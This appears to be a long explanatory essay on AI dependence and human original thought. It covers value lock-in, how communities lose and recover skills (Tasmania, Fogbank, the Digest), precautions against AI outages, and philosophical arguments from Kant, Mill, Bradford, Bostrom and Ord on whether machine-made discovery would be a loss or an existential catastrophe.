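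A society could also lock in its values without a dictator or the use of force. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones start with better theories. If moral progress works the same way, longer lives could slow it, because people with old views would stay in power. Designing AI systems, and perhaps children, to share their makers' values could also slow it. Forethought points out that a ruler would have little need to monitor citizens designed to agree with him.

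A group could gain permanent control in stages. Forethought describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, then another forty, and so on. This works only if holding power makes each later term safer as well as longer. As an illustration, a government with a 90 percent chance of surviving each term has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten terms, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If its risk of losing power instead starts at 10 percent and halves each term, it has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

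Lock-in could happen even if people kept having original ideas, but if they stopped, it could happen without anyone planning it. The people who chose the values of the first powerful AI systems might expect later generations to revise those values, but later generations might take their moral views from the systems instead.

### Reasons to expect change

Machines may come to reason about morality better than people do. They could compare more arguments, detect inconsistencies and give more attention to people whom it is convenient to ignore. If so, relying on them might correct mistakes sooner than waiting for another dissenter like Benjamin Lay. This would probably require inventive machines, because derivative ones could draw only on objections people had already raised.

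It is hard to tell whether a machine's moral reasoning is better or merely different. One could train a system only on texts from before 1600 and see whether it came to oppose slavery. Success would be encouraging, but those texts would include some critics of slavery, so the system might only be repeating them. A machine that rejected something everybody now accepts would look mistaken at first, as Lay did. People would need to understand its argument to tell whether it had made a discovery or an error.

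Even a good argument may not change what people do. Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures* argues that we should not expect people to converge on the right moral views and act on them, even after AGI gives them more opportunity to reflect. An AGI built to enforce a constitution would have the job of preventing changes, even if it could work out that they would be improvements.

Rival AI systems might give people more than one view to consider, unless the systems were as alike as the models Wenger and Kenett tested. Rivalry between countries might not bring change either. Forethought suggests that countries with different values could keep them indefinitely if new technology made territory much easier to defend than to conquer.

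*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that one AI system would suddenly outgrow all its competitors. It adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so the lock-in wouldn't be truly permanent. That may be true, but it would be little comfort to the people who lived in the meantime. The post also criticises MacAskill's wish for civilisation to have enough central power to pause change and limit competition between values, because such a power could itself lock values in.

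Values might also drift despite every precaution, as they always have. Forethought replies that past change is weak evidence about the future, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The example of the three copies shows how a government could prevent accidental changes to a text or a program. It would be harder to settle in advance how the values apply to new situations. A constitutional ban on cruelty leaves open whether it is cruel to switch off a digital mind, and the original AGI's training might not answer the question either. Whichever way the AGI ruled, the values in force would change slightly.

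People could also use the same technology to keep their society open to change. For example, they could have an AGI enforce regular elections and the right to publish objections, and leave everything else for later generations to decide. Those rules would protect anyone who disagreed with the machines, but people would still need to be able to come up with objections of their own.

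## What would happen if the machines failed?

People who relied on machines for their ideas would have to think for themselves again if the machines broke down, gave bad advice or became unavailable. How well they managed would depend on what had failed, how long the failure lasted and which skills had survived. No society has yet depended on AI and then lost it, so the evidence comes from older losses of skill. A formal model shows how a community can lose a skill that everybody wants to keep, and there are good records of a few attempts to recover lost skills. Conclusions about original thought drawn from this evidence rest mostly on argument.

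### Four kinds of failure

Kaminov (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure*, imagines losing access to AI through war, sanctions, a cyberattack, a shortage of chips or energy, or a provider's decision to withdraw it. He suggests asking whether an organisation or a country could run its essential services safely for a week, a month or a year without its best AI. His essay contains no data, but the question is a good one because different failures require different abilities.

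A short outage mostly calls for procedures that people already know. If a hospital's system for ordering drugs fails for a day, staff can go back to paper, as long as they still have the forms and know how to fill them in. Difficult questions can usually wait until the system returns, but not always. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but the pilots did not work out what was happening and let the aircraft stall. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

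If people lost most of their computers for years, they could no longer put off the difficult questions. If the heart drug stopped working in a new group of patients, for example, the old guidelines would not cover the problem, so doctors would have to think of an explanation and test it. They would also have to train their successors, while engineers tried to rebuild the computers without the AI that had helped to design them.

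A slow decline in the quality of AI advice might be harder to deal with because nothing would visibly stop. Forster's characters at least noticed that the bath water stank. If an AI system's error rate rose from 5 to 7 percent, doctors would need to check about 2,200 cases from before the rise and 2,200 from after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. They would have to establish the correct answers without relying on the AI. They would then have to find out whether the system had deteriorated, the patients had changed or their own checks were at fault.

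In a deliberate withdrawal, the machines still work, but whoever controls them cuts people off or sets new terms. Romer and Rosenthal's voting model suggests that the threat matters even if nobody carries it out, because voters with a worse fallback will accept worse proposals. Likewise, a country whose hospitals could manage for a year without foreign AI could refuse demands it would have to accept if patients would start dying within a week.

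Restoring a known procedure is easier than solving a new problem because people know what the result should be and can often follow written steps. With a new problem, they have to decide what to investigate, think of possible answers and judge them. A society could therefore survive many outages by following its manuals and still be helpless in the first outage the manuals didn't cover.

### How a community can lose a skill

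Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. They had no bone tools, although their ancestors had made them for thousands of years. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that they lost some skills because too few people were left to learn from one another. His model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

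This is the model of copying the most skilled person that Zhong and colleagues adapted to study AI. Call the difficulty of copying *a* and the spread of the learners' results *b* (their α and β). The best of *N* people is typically *b* ln *N* above the average, and the people who copy her end up *a* − 0.577*b* below her on average. From one generation to the next, average skill therefore changes by

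−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A larger group is more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well, by luck or experiment, and everyone else can then copy that person. If *a*/*b* is 9, the two parts of the equation balance at about 4,550 learners. The table sets *b* to 1 and compares this skill with an easier one, for which *a*/*b* is 6.

| Number of learners | Change in the harder skill per generation | Change in the easier skill per generation |
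|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| 4,550 | 0 | +3.0 |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 100 | −3.8 | −0.8 |

With 1,000 learners, the harder skill decays while the easier one keeps improving. This fits Henrich's reading of Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. He estimates that about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. After leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a particular craft, he puts the number of learners at about 800.

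The model also explains why a lost skill might not return. One person may reinvent a good fishing net, but if her neighbours copy it badly and their children copy them, the improvement soon disappears. In the Banks Islands, in the Pacific, people who had forgotten how to make canoes had begun to relearn by the mid-nineteenth century, but their new canoes were cruder than the old ones and still could not carry people beyond the island group.

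Archaeologists dispute how much the Tasmanians lost and why. Fish bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, but some of the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case people may never have fished much. Some researchers suggest that people gave up fishing because seals were a better source of food, and gave up warm clothing because grease protected them well enough from the cold. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which was colder, kept their nets, bone tools and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

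Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reject this kind of explanation more generally. They argue that models such as Henrich's link population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological evidence. One doubtful assumption is that everyone can identify and copy the best performer. Henrich shows that the threshold stays the same if people copy their parents some of the time, but that is only one of many ways to learn. Another doubtful assumption is that a lucky learner can surpass the person she copies by any amount. With a limit, extra learners would soon make little difference.

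The threshold is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured for any real craft. If *a*/*b* were 8 instead of 9, about 1,670 learners would be enough, and if it were 10, the skill would need about 12,400. The model gives a plausible reason why small groups might lose difficult skills, but it can't show how many people a particular skill needs.

It carries over only partly to societies with writing. Books let people learn from experts who are far away or dead, which makes copying easier and enlarges the group they can learn from. But the number that matters is how many people learn a skill, and that can fall while the population grows. If one person in a million among eight billion learned to do research without AI, there would be 8,000 learners, enough for the harder skill in the table. But if rival companies or countries split them into ten groups of 800 that shared nothing,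 each group would be too small.

### What the instructions leave out

Some skills fade even when the instructions survive. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on know-how that people pass on in person. If no new generation learned it, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

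Part of the evidence is how badly physicists underestimated the work of building the first atomic bomb, which MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The Soviet and British programmes began by trying to reproduce an American design, but still had to work out a great deal for themselves.

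There is also evidence that people can achieve a lot using written knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret American experiment in the 1960s in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb using only public information. They eventually produced a design that experts considered credible, but nobody built it, so the experiment didn't test whether they could have manufactured a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people could draw on experience from civilian nuclear power, and that knowing a task is possible makes repeating it easier.

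The United States had trouble even restarting a process it had used before. Fogbank is a secret material in some American warheads. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, planned to make it again after a gap of about ten years. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government agencies, few records of the process existed, almost all the experts had left, and only a small pilot plant remained. Problems with Fogbank delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and added $69 million to its cost.

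TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos journal, reports that staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new material was purer than the old. The warheads needed the impurity, so staff had to revise the process to make the material impure enough. The original makers may not have known that the impurity mattered, in which case even careful records of what they were trying to do would have missed it.

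The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces answers in which the NNSA denied having lost the recipe. The NNSA blamed the normal difficulties of starting complex production, though it admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. The Center thought poor planning was at least as important, and GAO also found serious management mistakes, including the late opening of the new plant. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that advocates of new warheads used the supposed loss to support their case. Lost know-how was therefore only part of the problem, but the NNSA and its auditors agree that it contributed.

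The NNSA recovered Fogbank in about eight years, with modern laboratories and plenty of money. People recovering from a long loss of computing might have neither. The task could be harder if the machines had been inventive, because people might never have known some of the missing details. If the machines had been derivative, their ideas would have come from people, and someone might still find them in a library.

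### Learning that people recovered from a book

Medieval Europe recovered much of Roman legal reasoning from texts, as Peter Stein describes in *Roman Law in European History* (1999). In 533, the emperor Justinian published the Digest, a large collection of extracts from Roman jurists. Western Europeans then almost stopped using it, and there is no surviving record of its use there from between 603 and 1076. Around 1100, scholars in Bologna began to teach from it. They compared passages, explained difficult words and tried to reconcile contradictions. In the thirteenth century, one of their successors, Accursius, compiled nearly 97,000 notes on Justinian's law books.

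The recovery depended partly on luck, since a sixth-century manuscript of the Digest had survived in Italy. But educated people could still read Latin, and simpler forms of Roman law had remained in use, so the scholars had something to build on. Cities, rulers and the Church wanted trained lawyers, which gave students a reason to pay for years of study.

The contents of the Digest also helped, because they showed how jurists had argued about particular cases, including where they disagreed. Readers could learn how to reason as well as what to conclude, and could check their understanding of one passage against another without any equipment. Readers of the Fogbank records could not check their understanding this way, because the only real test was to make the material and see whether it worked.

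Students of the Digest eventually went beyond it. In the fourteenth century, when scholars had been teaching the book for more than two hundred years, Bartolus of Sassoferrato used Roman law to work out whose rules should apply when people from different Italian cities dealt with one another. The old texts gave little guidance on this problem.

### Would original thought be harder to recover than a craft?

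Learning to have ideas again should in one way be easier than recovering a lost technology, because it needs no special materials or equipment. In Boden's example, a twelve-year-old girl who has not read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting, as Shakespeare did. Children who grew up after the machines failed would presumably also have ideas that were new to them, whatever their parents had forgotten.

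Ideas that are new to everyone usually take more preparation. A medical researcher has to know what others have tried, recognise a question she has some chance of answering, and give up on a bad idea before spending years on it. Students learn much of this from supervisors. Books can help, particularly if they include failed attempts as well as results, but a student still needs someone to read her plan and tell her if it is too ambitious.

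A few surviving teachers could make recovery much faster. Suppose 100 people could still do research unaided, and each trained five others every ten years who then taught at the same rate. There would be 600 researchers after ten years and 21,600 after thirty. With no teachers at all, people would have to begin like the scholars in Bologna. Even with teachers, recovery could go wrong if each new group learned less than the one before. Judging by Henrich's model, this is more likely when there are few people to learn from.

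The failure would create many problems that people could hope to solve, such as keeping water clean without automated controls. They would have strong reasons to solve them and would soon see whether a solution worked. But they might have little time for questions without immediate use. Someone would have to feed and house people who studied mathematics or argued about justice, and the people running institutions that had long left this work to machines might have forgotten why anyone was ever paid to do it.

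No one has measured how long such a recovery would take. People would probably regain everyday ingenuity quickly and advanced science slowly, because advanced science needs many specialists at once.

### Keeping skills in reserve

Regular practice without AI is the most obvious precaution, and aviation offers some evidence about what to practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, but it suggests that practising only the physical part of a task may not be enough.

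Occasional practice may not be enough either. The Polish doctors still did some bowel examinations without AI after their centres introduced it. If AI was the reason they found fewer growths, that practice did not prevent the decline. Researchers could run a trial that assigns doctors different amounts of unaided work to find out how much they need to keep their skills.

Preserved explanations would help people relearn what they had lost. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described an effort by American weapons laboratories to record what their scientists knew before it disappeared. Five years later, the NNSA still had few records of how to make Fogbank, so an archive can easily miss something that turns out to matter. Explanations of why each step works would be more useful than instructions alone, because people could use them to work out what they can safely change. The explanations would also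 need to be on paper. People could read the Digest without any equipment, but a digital archive would be useless if computers were unavailable for a long time.

Communities that abstain from AI could preserve skills that are hard to write down. By Henrich's equation, an isolated community of 1,000 learners could maintain skills with *a*/*b* up to about 7.5, while one of 100 could manage only about 5.2. The communities would therefore do better to keep in touch with one another. But in Zhong and colleagues' model, too much contact with people who use AI as a substitute could spread that habit before the abstainers' advantage showed. The communities would also have to earn a living while competing with people who had AI.

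Having several independent AI systems protects mainly against outages and withdrawal. If three systems each fail on 1 percent of days and the failures are unrelated, all three will be down together about once in 2,700 years. If they share a power supply that fails one day in a thousand, all three will go down about once in three years. The systems may also make the same errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

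These reserves cost money, and Kaminov points out that they look more wasteful as AI becomes more reliable. He recommends that hospitals, utilities and governments regularly operate without their strongest AI tools. A drill that only requires staff to find the paper forms prepares them for a short outage. To test whether they could cope with a longer one, a hospital would have to give them a case the manual doesn't cover, such as a drug that has stopped working in some patients, and see whether they could propose explanations and a way to choose between them.

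## Would it be a loss if everything else went well?

Suppose the machines never fail, always serve people's interests and keep making discoveries. When a heart drug stops working in some patients, an AI system finds the cause, designs a better drug and explains it to anyone who is curious. People live long and healthy lives but no longer have ideas of their own. The only remaining objection to this arrangement is that having ideas is valuable apart from the results. No experiment could show whether that is true, so both sides have to rely on philosophical argument.

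The philosopher Sasha Mudd asks in Prospect whether people should want an automated future even if they could reach it without harm. She answers that people value human intelligence partly for the way they acquire it, because learning teaches them to put up with frustration, question their prejudices and work with people who think differently. A society that always skipped the learning, she argues, would lack these virtues. But a student can learn patience by working through a theorem that is two thousand years old, so Mudd's argument gives people a reason to work things out but not to be the first to do so. If the other arguments are like hers, people could keep most of what matters while machines made all the discoveries.

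### Using one's own understanding

Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), complains that most people gladly remain minors all their lives. They rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a physician to choose their diet. He calls this nonage, the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He blames it mostly on laziness and cowardice, but says the guardians who think for others make it worse by exaggerating the danger of thinking for oneself.

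Kant would probably object even to benevolent machines that gave good advice and had no wish to keep people dependent. He allows people to postpone their own enlightenment for a time, but says that giving it up altogether, for themselves or their descendants, violates the sacred rights of humanity. He also criticises a monarch who supervises his subjects' religious writings, even when the monarch acts on his own best insight.

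Kant would find it harder to criticise a doctor who follows an AI system because she has checked its record, since she used her own judgement in deciding to trust it. His complaint applies better to her grandchildren, if they trust the system only because everybody else does and couldn't judge its reasons if they tried.

Kant's argument doesn't require new ideas. A student does what he asks if she checks every step of a machine's proof and accepts it because she sees that it works. But he expects a few independent thinkers, some of them guardians, to spread the habit of thinking for themselves to everyone else. If no such people were left, the machines might have to spread it, perhaps by holding back an answer until people had tried to find it.

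### Choosing one's own life

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines machines in human form that build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own time, whom he considered stunted, for these machines. His example doesn't quite fit a future in which people live alongside the machines rather than being replaced by them.

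Mill's remarks about a person who lets others choose his plan of life are more relevant. Mill accepts that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what he would be worth as a human being. He argues that people develop judgement and self-control only by making choices, just as they develop muscles only by using them.

Mill also argues that a life, like a coat, has to fit the person, who needs either one made to measure or a whole warehouse to choose from. A sufficiently good AI system could presumably design a life to measure, which would make this argument for letting people choose much weaker. But Mill thinks a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", and no designer can provide that. Someone might still make the AI system's plan their own, provided that they thought about it and could have turned it down.

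None of this requires new ideas. Someone who becomes a nurse after careful thought has chosen for herself, although millions of people made the same choice before her. Mill also values originality, and says that life would become a stagnant pool without the few people who start new practices. But his main reason is that everyone else benefits, and inventive machines could provide that benefit. He even says that the honour of the average person is that he can follow a good initiative "with his eyes open".

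Mill warns that unoriginal people can't see what use originality would be to them. If he is right, a population's contentment is poor evidence that nothing is missing. But someone could use the same argument to condemn almost any way of life that people are content with, so it can't establish a loss by itself.

### Difficulty and achievement

People often say that a thing was worth doing because it was hard. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises a theory of why this might be true. She argues that an achievement is a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that ends in some product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top hardly is. Tying shoelaces, which is easy for most people, is an achievement for a man with one arm.

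An achievement can be valuable even if its product is not. Climbing a mountain can be a valuable achievement, though being on top of it has no value in itself. Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that even a product as valuable as a cure for cancer doesn't account for all the value of the achievement. The rest comes from exercising capacities central to human life, since we use the will to do something difficult and reason to do it competently.

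On this theory, a student who struggles for a month to prove an old theorem has achieved something, even if a machine could prove it in a second. Bradford points out that people bake their own bread when they could easily buy better bread. They would hardly do this in their free time if they saw no value in the effort.

In *Review of Gwen Bradford*, von Kriegstein (2016) objects that Bradford's theory of achievement measures difficulty only by a person's own effort. By that measure, winning Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for the swimmer Michael Phelps than swimming a mile is for a child who tries just as hard. Proving an old theorem again could likewise be as great an achievement as discovering it. Anyone who doubts this thinks discovery has some value that repetition lacks.

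Part of that value may come from how a discovery helps other people. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, say that the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed, how much effort or sacrifice it took and whether she acted voluntarily. The student's proof may have taken a great deal of effort, but nobody else needed it. A society in which machines always made discoveries first could therefore still have plenty of achievements, but it would lose the ones that combine great effort with great benefit to others.

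Danaher and Nyholm also describe work in which machines make the plans and people carry them out. For example, an algorithm designs a fuel-efficient car and workers build it. A doctor running a trial designed by an AI system would be in a similar position. She would still help her patients, and running the trial well might be hard, but the AI would have done the creative part.

*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) argues that achievement is a matter of beating others. On that view machines would do more damage, because people might have no intellectual achievements left if machines counted as competitors. The Go champion Lee Sedol seems to have felt something like this. When he retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, he said that even becoming number one would not put him at the top. But runners don't feel beaten by cars, because cars don't compete in footraces.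 People could likewise keep machines out of a mathematics competition, though it wouldn't be sensible to keep them out of the search for a cure for a disease.

### Understanding what the machines find

Understanding may also be good in itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding always involves success through one's own ability, and that people value such success for its own sake. A surgeon who picks the right blood vessel by luck helps the patient as much as one who knows which it is, but we admire only the second surgeon's success.

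Whiting, in *Epistemic value and achievement*, disagrees because he thinks a person can come to understand something without achieving anything. One of Pritchard's own examples gives this some support. A homeowner asks a fire officer why his house burned down and understands once he gets the correct explanation, though the officer did nearly all the work. If the homeowner's understanding is still worth having for its own sake, its value can't depend on how hard he worked for it.

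On either view, the homeowner didn't have to discover the cause himself. Machines that made discoveries and explained them well could therefore give people more to understand than any earlier generation had, at least until the discoveries became as baffling as those in Chiang's story.

Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can understand something without being aware that they understand it. Pritchard and the philosopher Stephen Grimm reply that people who think their star sign explains their life also feel that they understand, and are wrong. People might therefore still need to test their understanding without the AI, but they could pass such a test without discovering anything.

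### How much depends on being first

Most people never think of anything new to the world, and many of them live well. Such originality is also scarce by nature, because a discovery can be made only once. A nurse who raises a family, sings in a choir and thinks hard about how to vote would lose little of this if machines made every discovery. It would be strange to say that her life had always lacked what matters most.

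She might still care that other people make discoveries. Danaher and Nyholm quote the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote that AlphaGo's victory did not feel like a win for humanity in the way the moon landing did. Millions of people were proud of the moon landing although they had no part in it. If machines made all the discoveries, everyone would lose this kind of pride. They could still be proud that people built the first machines, but that might come to resemble pride in a distant ancestor.

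Pride in making a discovery ourselves is a weak reason to delay a cure. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a month, and researchers working alone would take five years to find a treatment that a machine could provide today. Waiting for them would mean 60,000 more deaths. Bradford's theory doesn't imply that we should wait, because she accepts that obligations to others are often more important than achievement. Researchers who wanted to work out the treatment for themselves could still do so by not reading the explanation, while hospitals used the treatment at once.

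Those researchers would be treating medicine as a puzzle whose answer was already available. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher considers a future something like this worth hoping for. He begins the book by announcing that human obsolescence is imminent, though in the Futures Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* he said this was partly hyperbole and that he meant people were becoming less useful for making changes in the world. He describes work as bad for most people most of the time and welcomes its end, but he thinks automating everything else poses serious threats to meaning.

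Danaher considers whether people could stay useful by merging with their technology. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this because it would make them too dependent on the technology and keep them working. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia" in which people devote themselves to games. Chess gives some reason to think that people would keep playing games that machines play better. Computers have been able to beat the best human players since the late 1990s, and people still study chess, play it and watch each other play.

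Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), considers a more extreme case, a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical task requires human effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias still had problems but handled them better. In Bostrom's, even jogging would be pointless if tiny machines could keep people fit. The Independent quotes his suggestion that parents might slightly harm their children by looking after them personally.

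Bostrom nevertheless thinks that life could be good there. He names five sources of value that might remain: pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, purposes they set themselves, and purposes that come from their ties to others. Only the last seems to need ideas that no machine supplied. If a woman wants her grandson to write a song for her birthday, a better song from a machine won't do. He has to write it himself, though other people may have had the same musical ideas before.

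Games might not be enough. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* argues that work is an important setting for achievement, even though much of it has been degrading. Doing a job well also provides something that others need, which playing a game well usually doesn't.

The other reason comes from *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which the philosopher Bernard Suits describes a utopia where all the houses are built and all the science is done. Some of its people take up carpentry and research anyway, as games. Suits imagines that they eventually decide a life of games is hardly worth living, and persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. This is only a story, but it describes a real difficulty. The researcher who avoids reading the machine's explanation may enjoy her work less if she can't forget that nobody is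 waiting for the result.

### Machines as heirs

Another reply is that human thought would not end if machines took it over, because the machines would be its heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and he expected people to fade away eventually like ageing parents. Present AI systems do learn largely from human writing. A mathematics teacher whose students surpass her usually feels proud, and it may be prejudice to feel differently when the students are machines.

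But the teacher can still do mathematics after her students surpass her. If she had stopped thinking when they overtook her, their success would be some comfort but would not make up for the loss. It also matters whether the machines have experiences. If they felt nothing, they could still cure diseases and prove theorems, and people could enjoy the results, but nobody would feel the excitement of finding them.

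Even if the machines do have experiences, they differ from heirs, who are free to pursue interests of their own. The machines in this future always serve people's interests, and the more devoted they are, the more they resemble servants rather than children. If they became independent enough to be true heirs, people could no longer count on them to put people first.

### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

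Some philosophers reserve the term *existential catastrophe* for events that permanently ruin the future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts some futures in which people survive as existential catastrophes. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest possible control over nature. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way.

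If derivative machines led people to stop having ideas, technology would level off, and the stagnation could be permanent. But if each generation had a 1 percent chance of starting to think for itself again, the chance that none of the next 500 did so would be less than 1 percent. Stagnation would be permanent only if something kept the chance of recovery close to zero, or if a danger people couldn't overcome, such as a new disease, killed them before they recovered.

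Inventive machines could reach technological maturity without people's ideas. The question would then be whether the result was dismally flawed. That is hard to believe if people still understood what the machines found, made their own choices and did difficult things. It is easier to believe if people had given up all thinking, since Kant and Mill would say they had lost much of what makes a human life valuable.

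Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Potential depends on which futures remain possible, so the definition focuses more on whether people keep the ability to think for themselves than on whether they use it. People who could resume thinking for themselves but chose not to would still have that potential. Kant makes a similar distinction when he allows people to postpone enlightenment but not to renounce it.

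The answer also depends on whose achievements count. Bostrom defines existential risk by what happens to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. Ord says that "humanity" should include any new moral agents that people create. So if the machines are moral agents, their discoveries could fulfil humanity's potential. But Ord also warns that people might willingly replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel.

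Other definitions don't count machines' achievements in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count it as an existential outcome if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, even if they remain prosperous. Handing decisions to machines isn't enough to meet this definition, because people may still be able to take them back. KunYuan, the founder of an AI company, goes further in a forum essay, treating the loss of human judgement as an existential harm even if society keeps running smoothly. The essay offers no evidence that such a loss would be permanent.

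The table applies these ideas to both kinds of machine. It assumes that people survive and live comfortably.

| Machines | People could start having ideas again | They never could, and machine achievements count | They never could, and machine achievements don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | A long pause | Permanent stagnation | Permanent stagnation |
| Inventive | No catastrophe | Probably no catastrophe | Flawed realisation, if people's own thinking was most of what mattered |

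If machines are derivative, they achieve hardly anything, so it makes no difference whether their achievements count. If they are inventive, the verdict depends on whether their achievements count and on how much of the value of a good future would have come from people's own ideas. If that share was a tenth, losing it for ever would leave nine tenths, too much to call the future ruined. But if civilisation could last for millions of years, that tenth might still be worth more than everything people have achieved so far.
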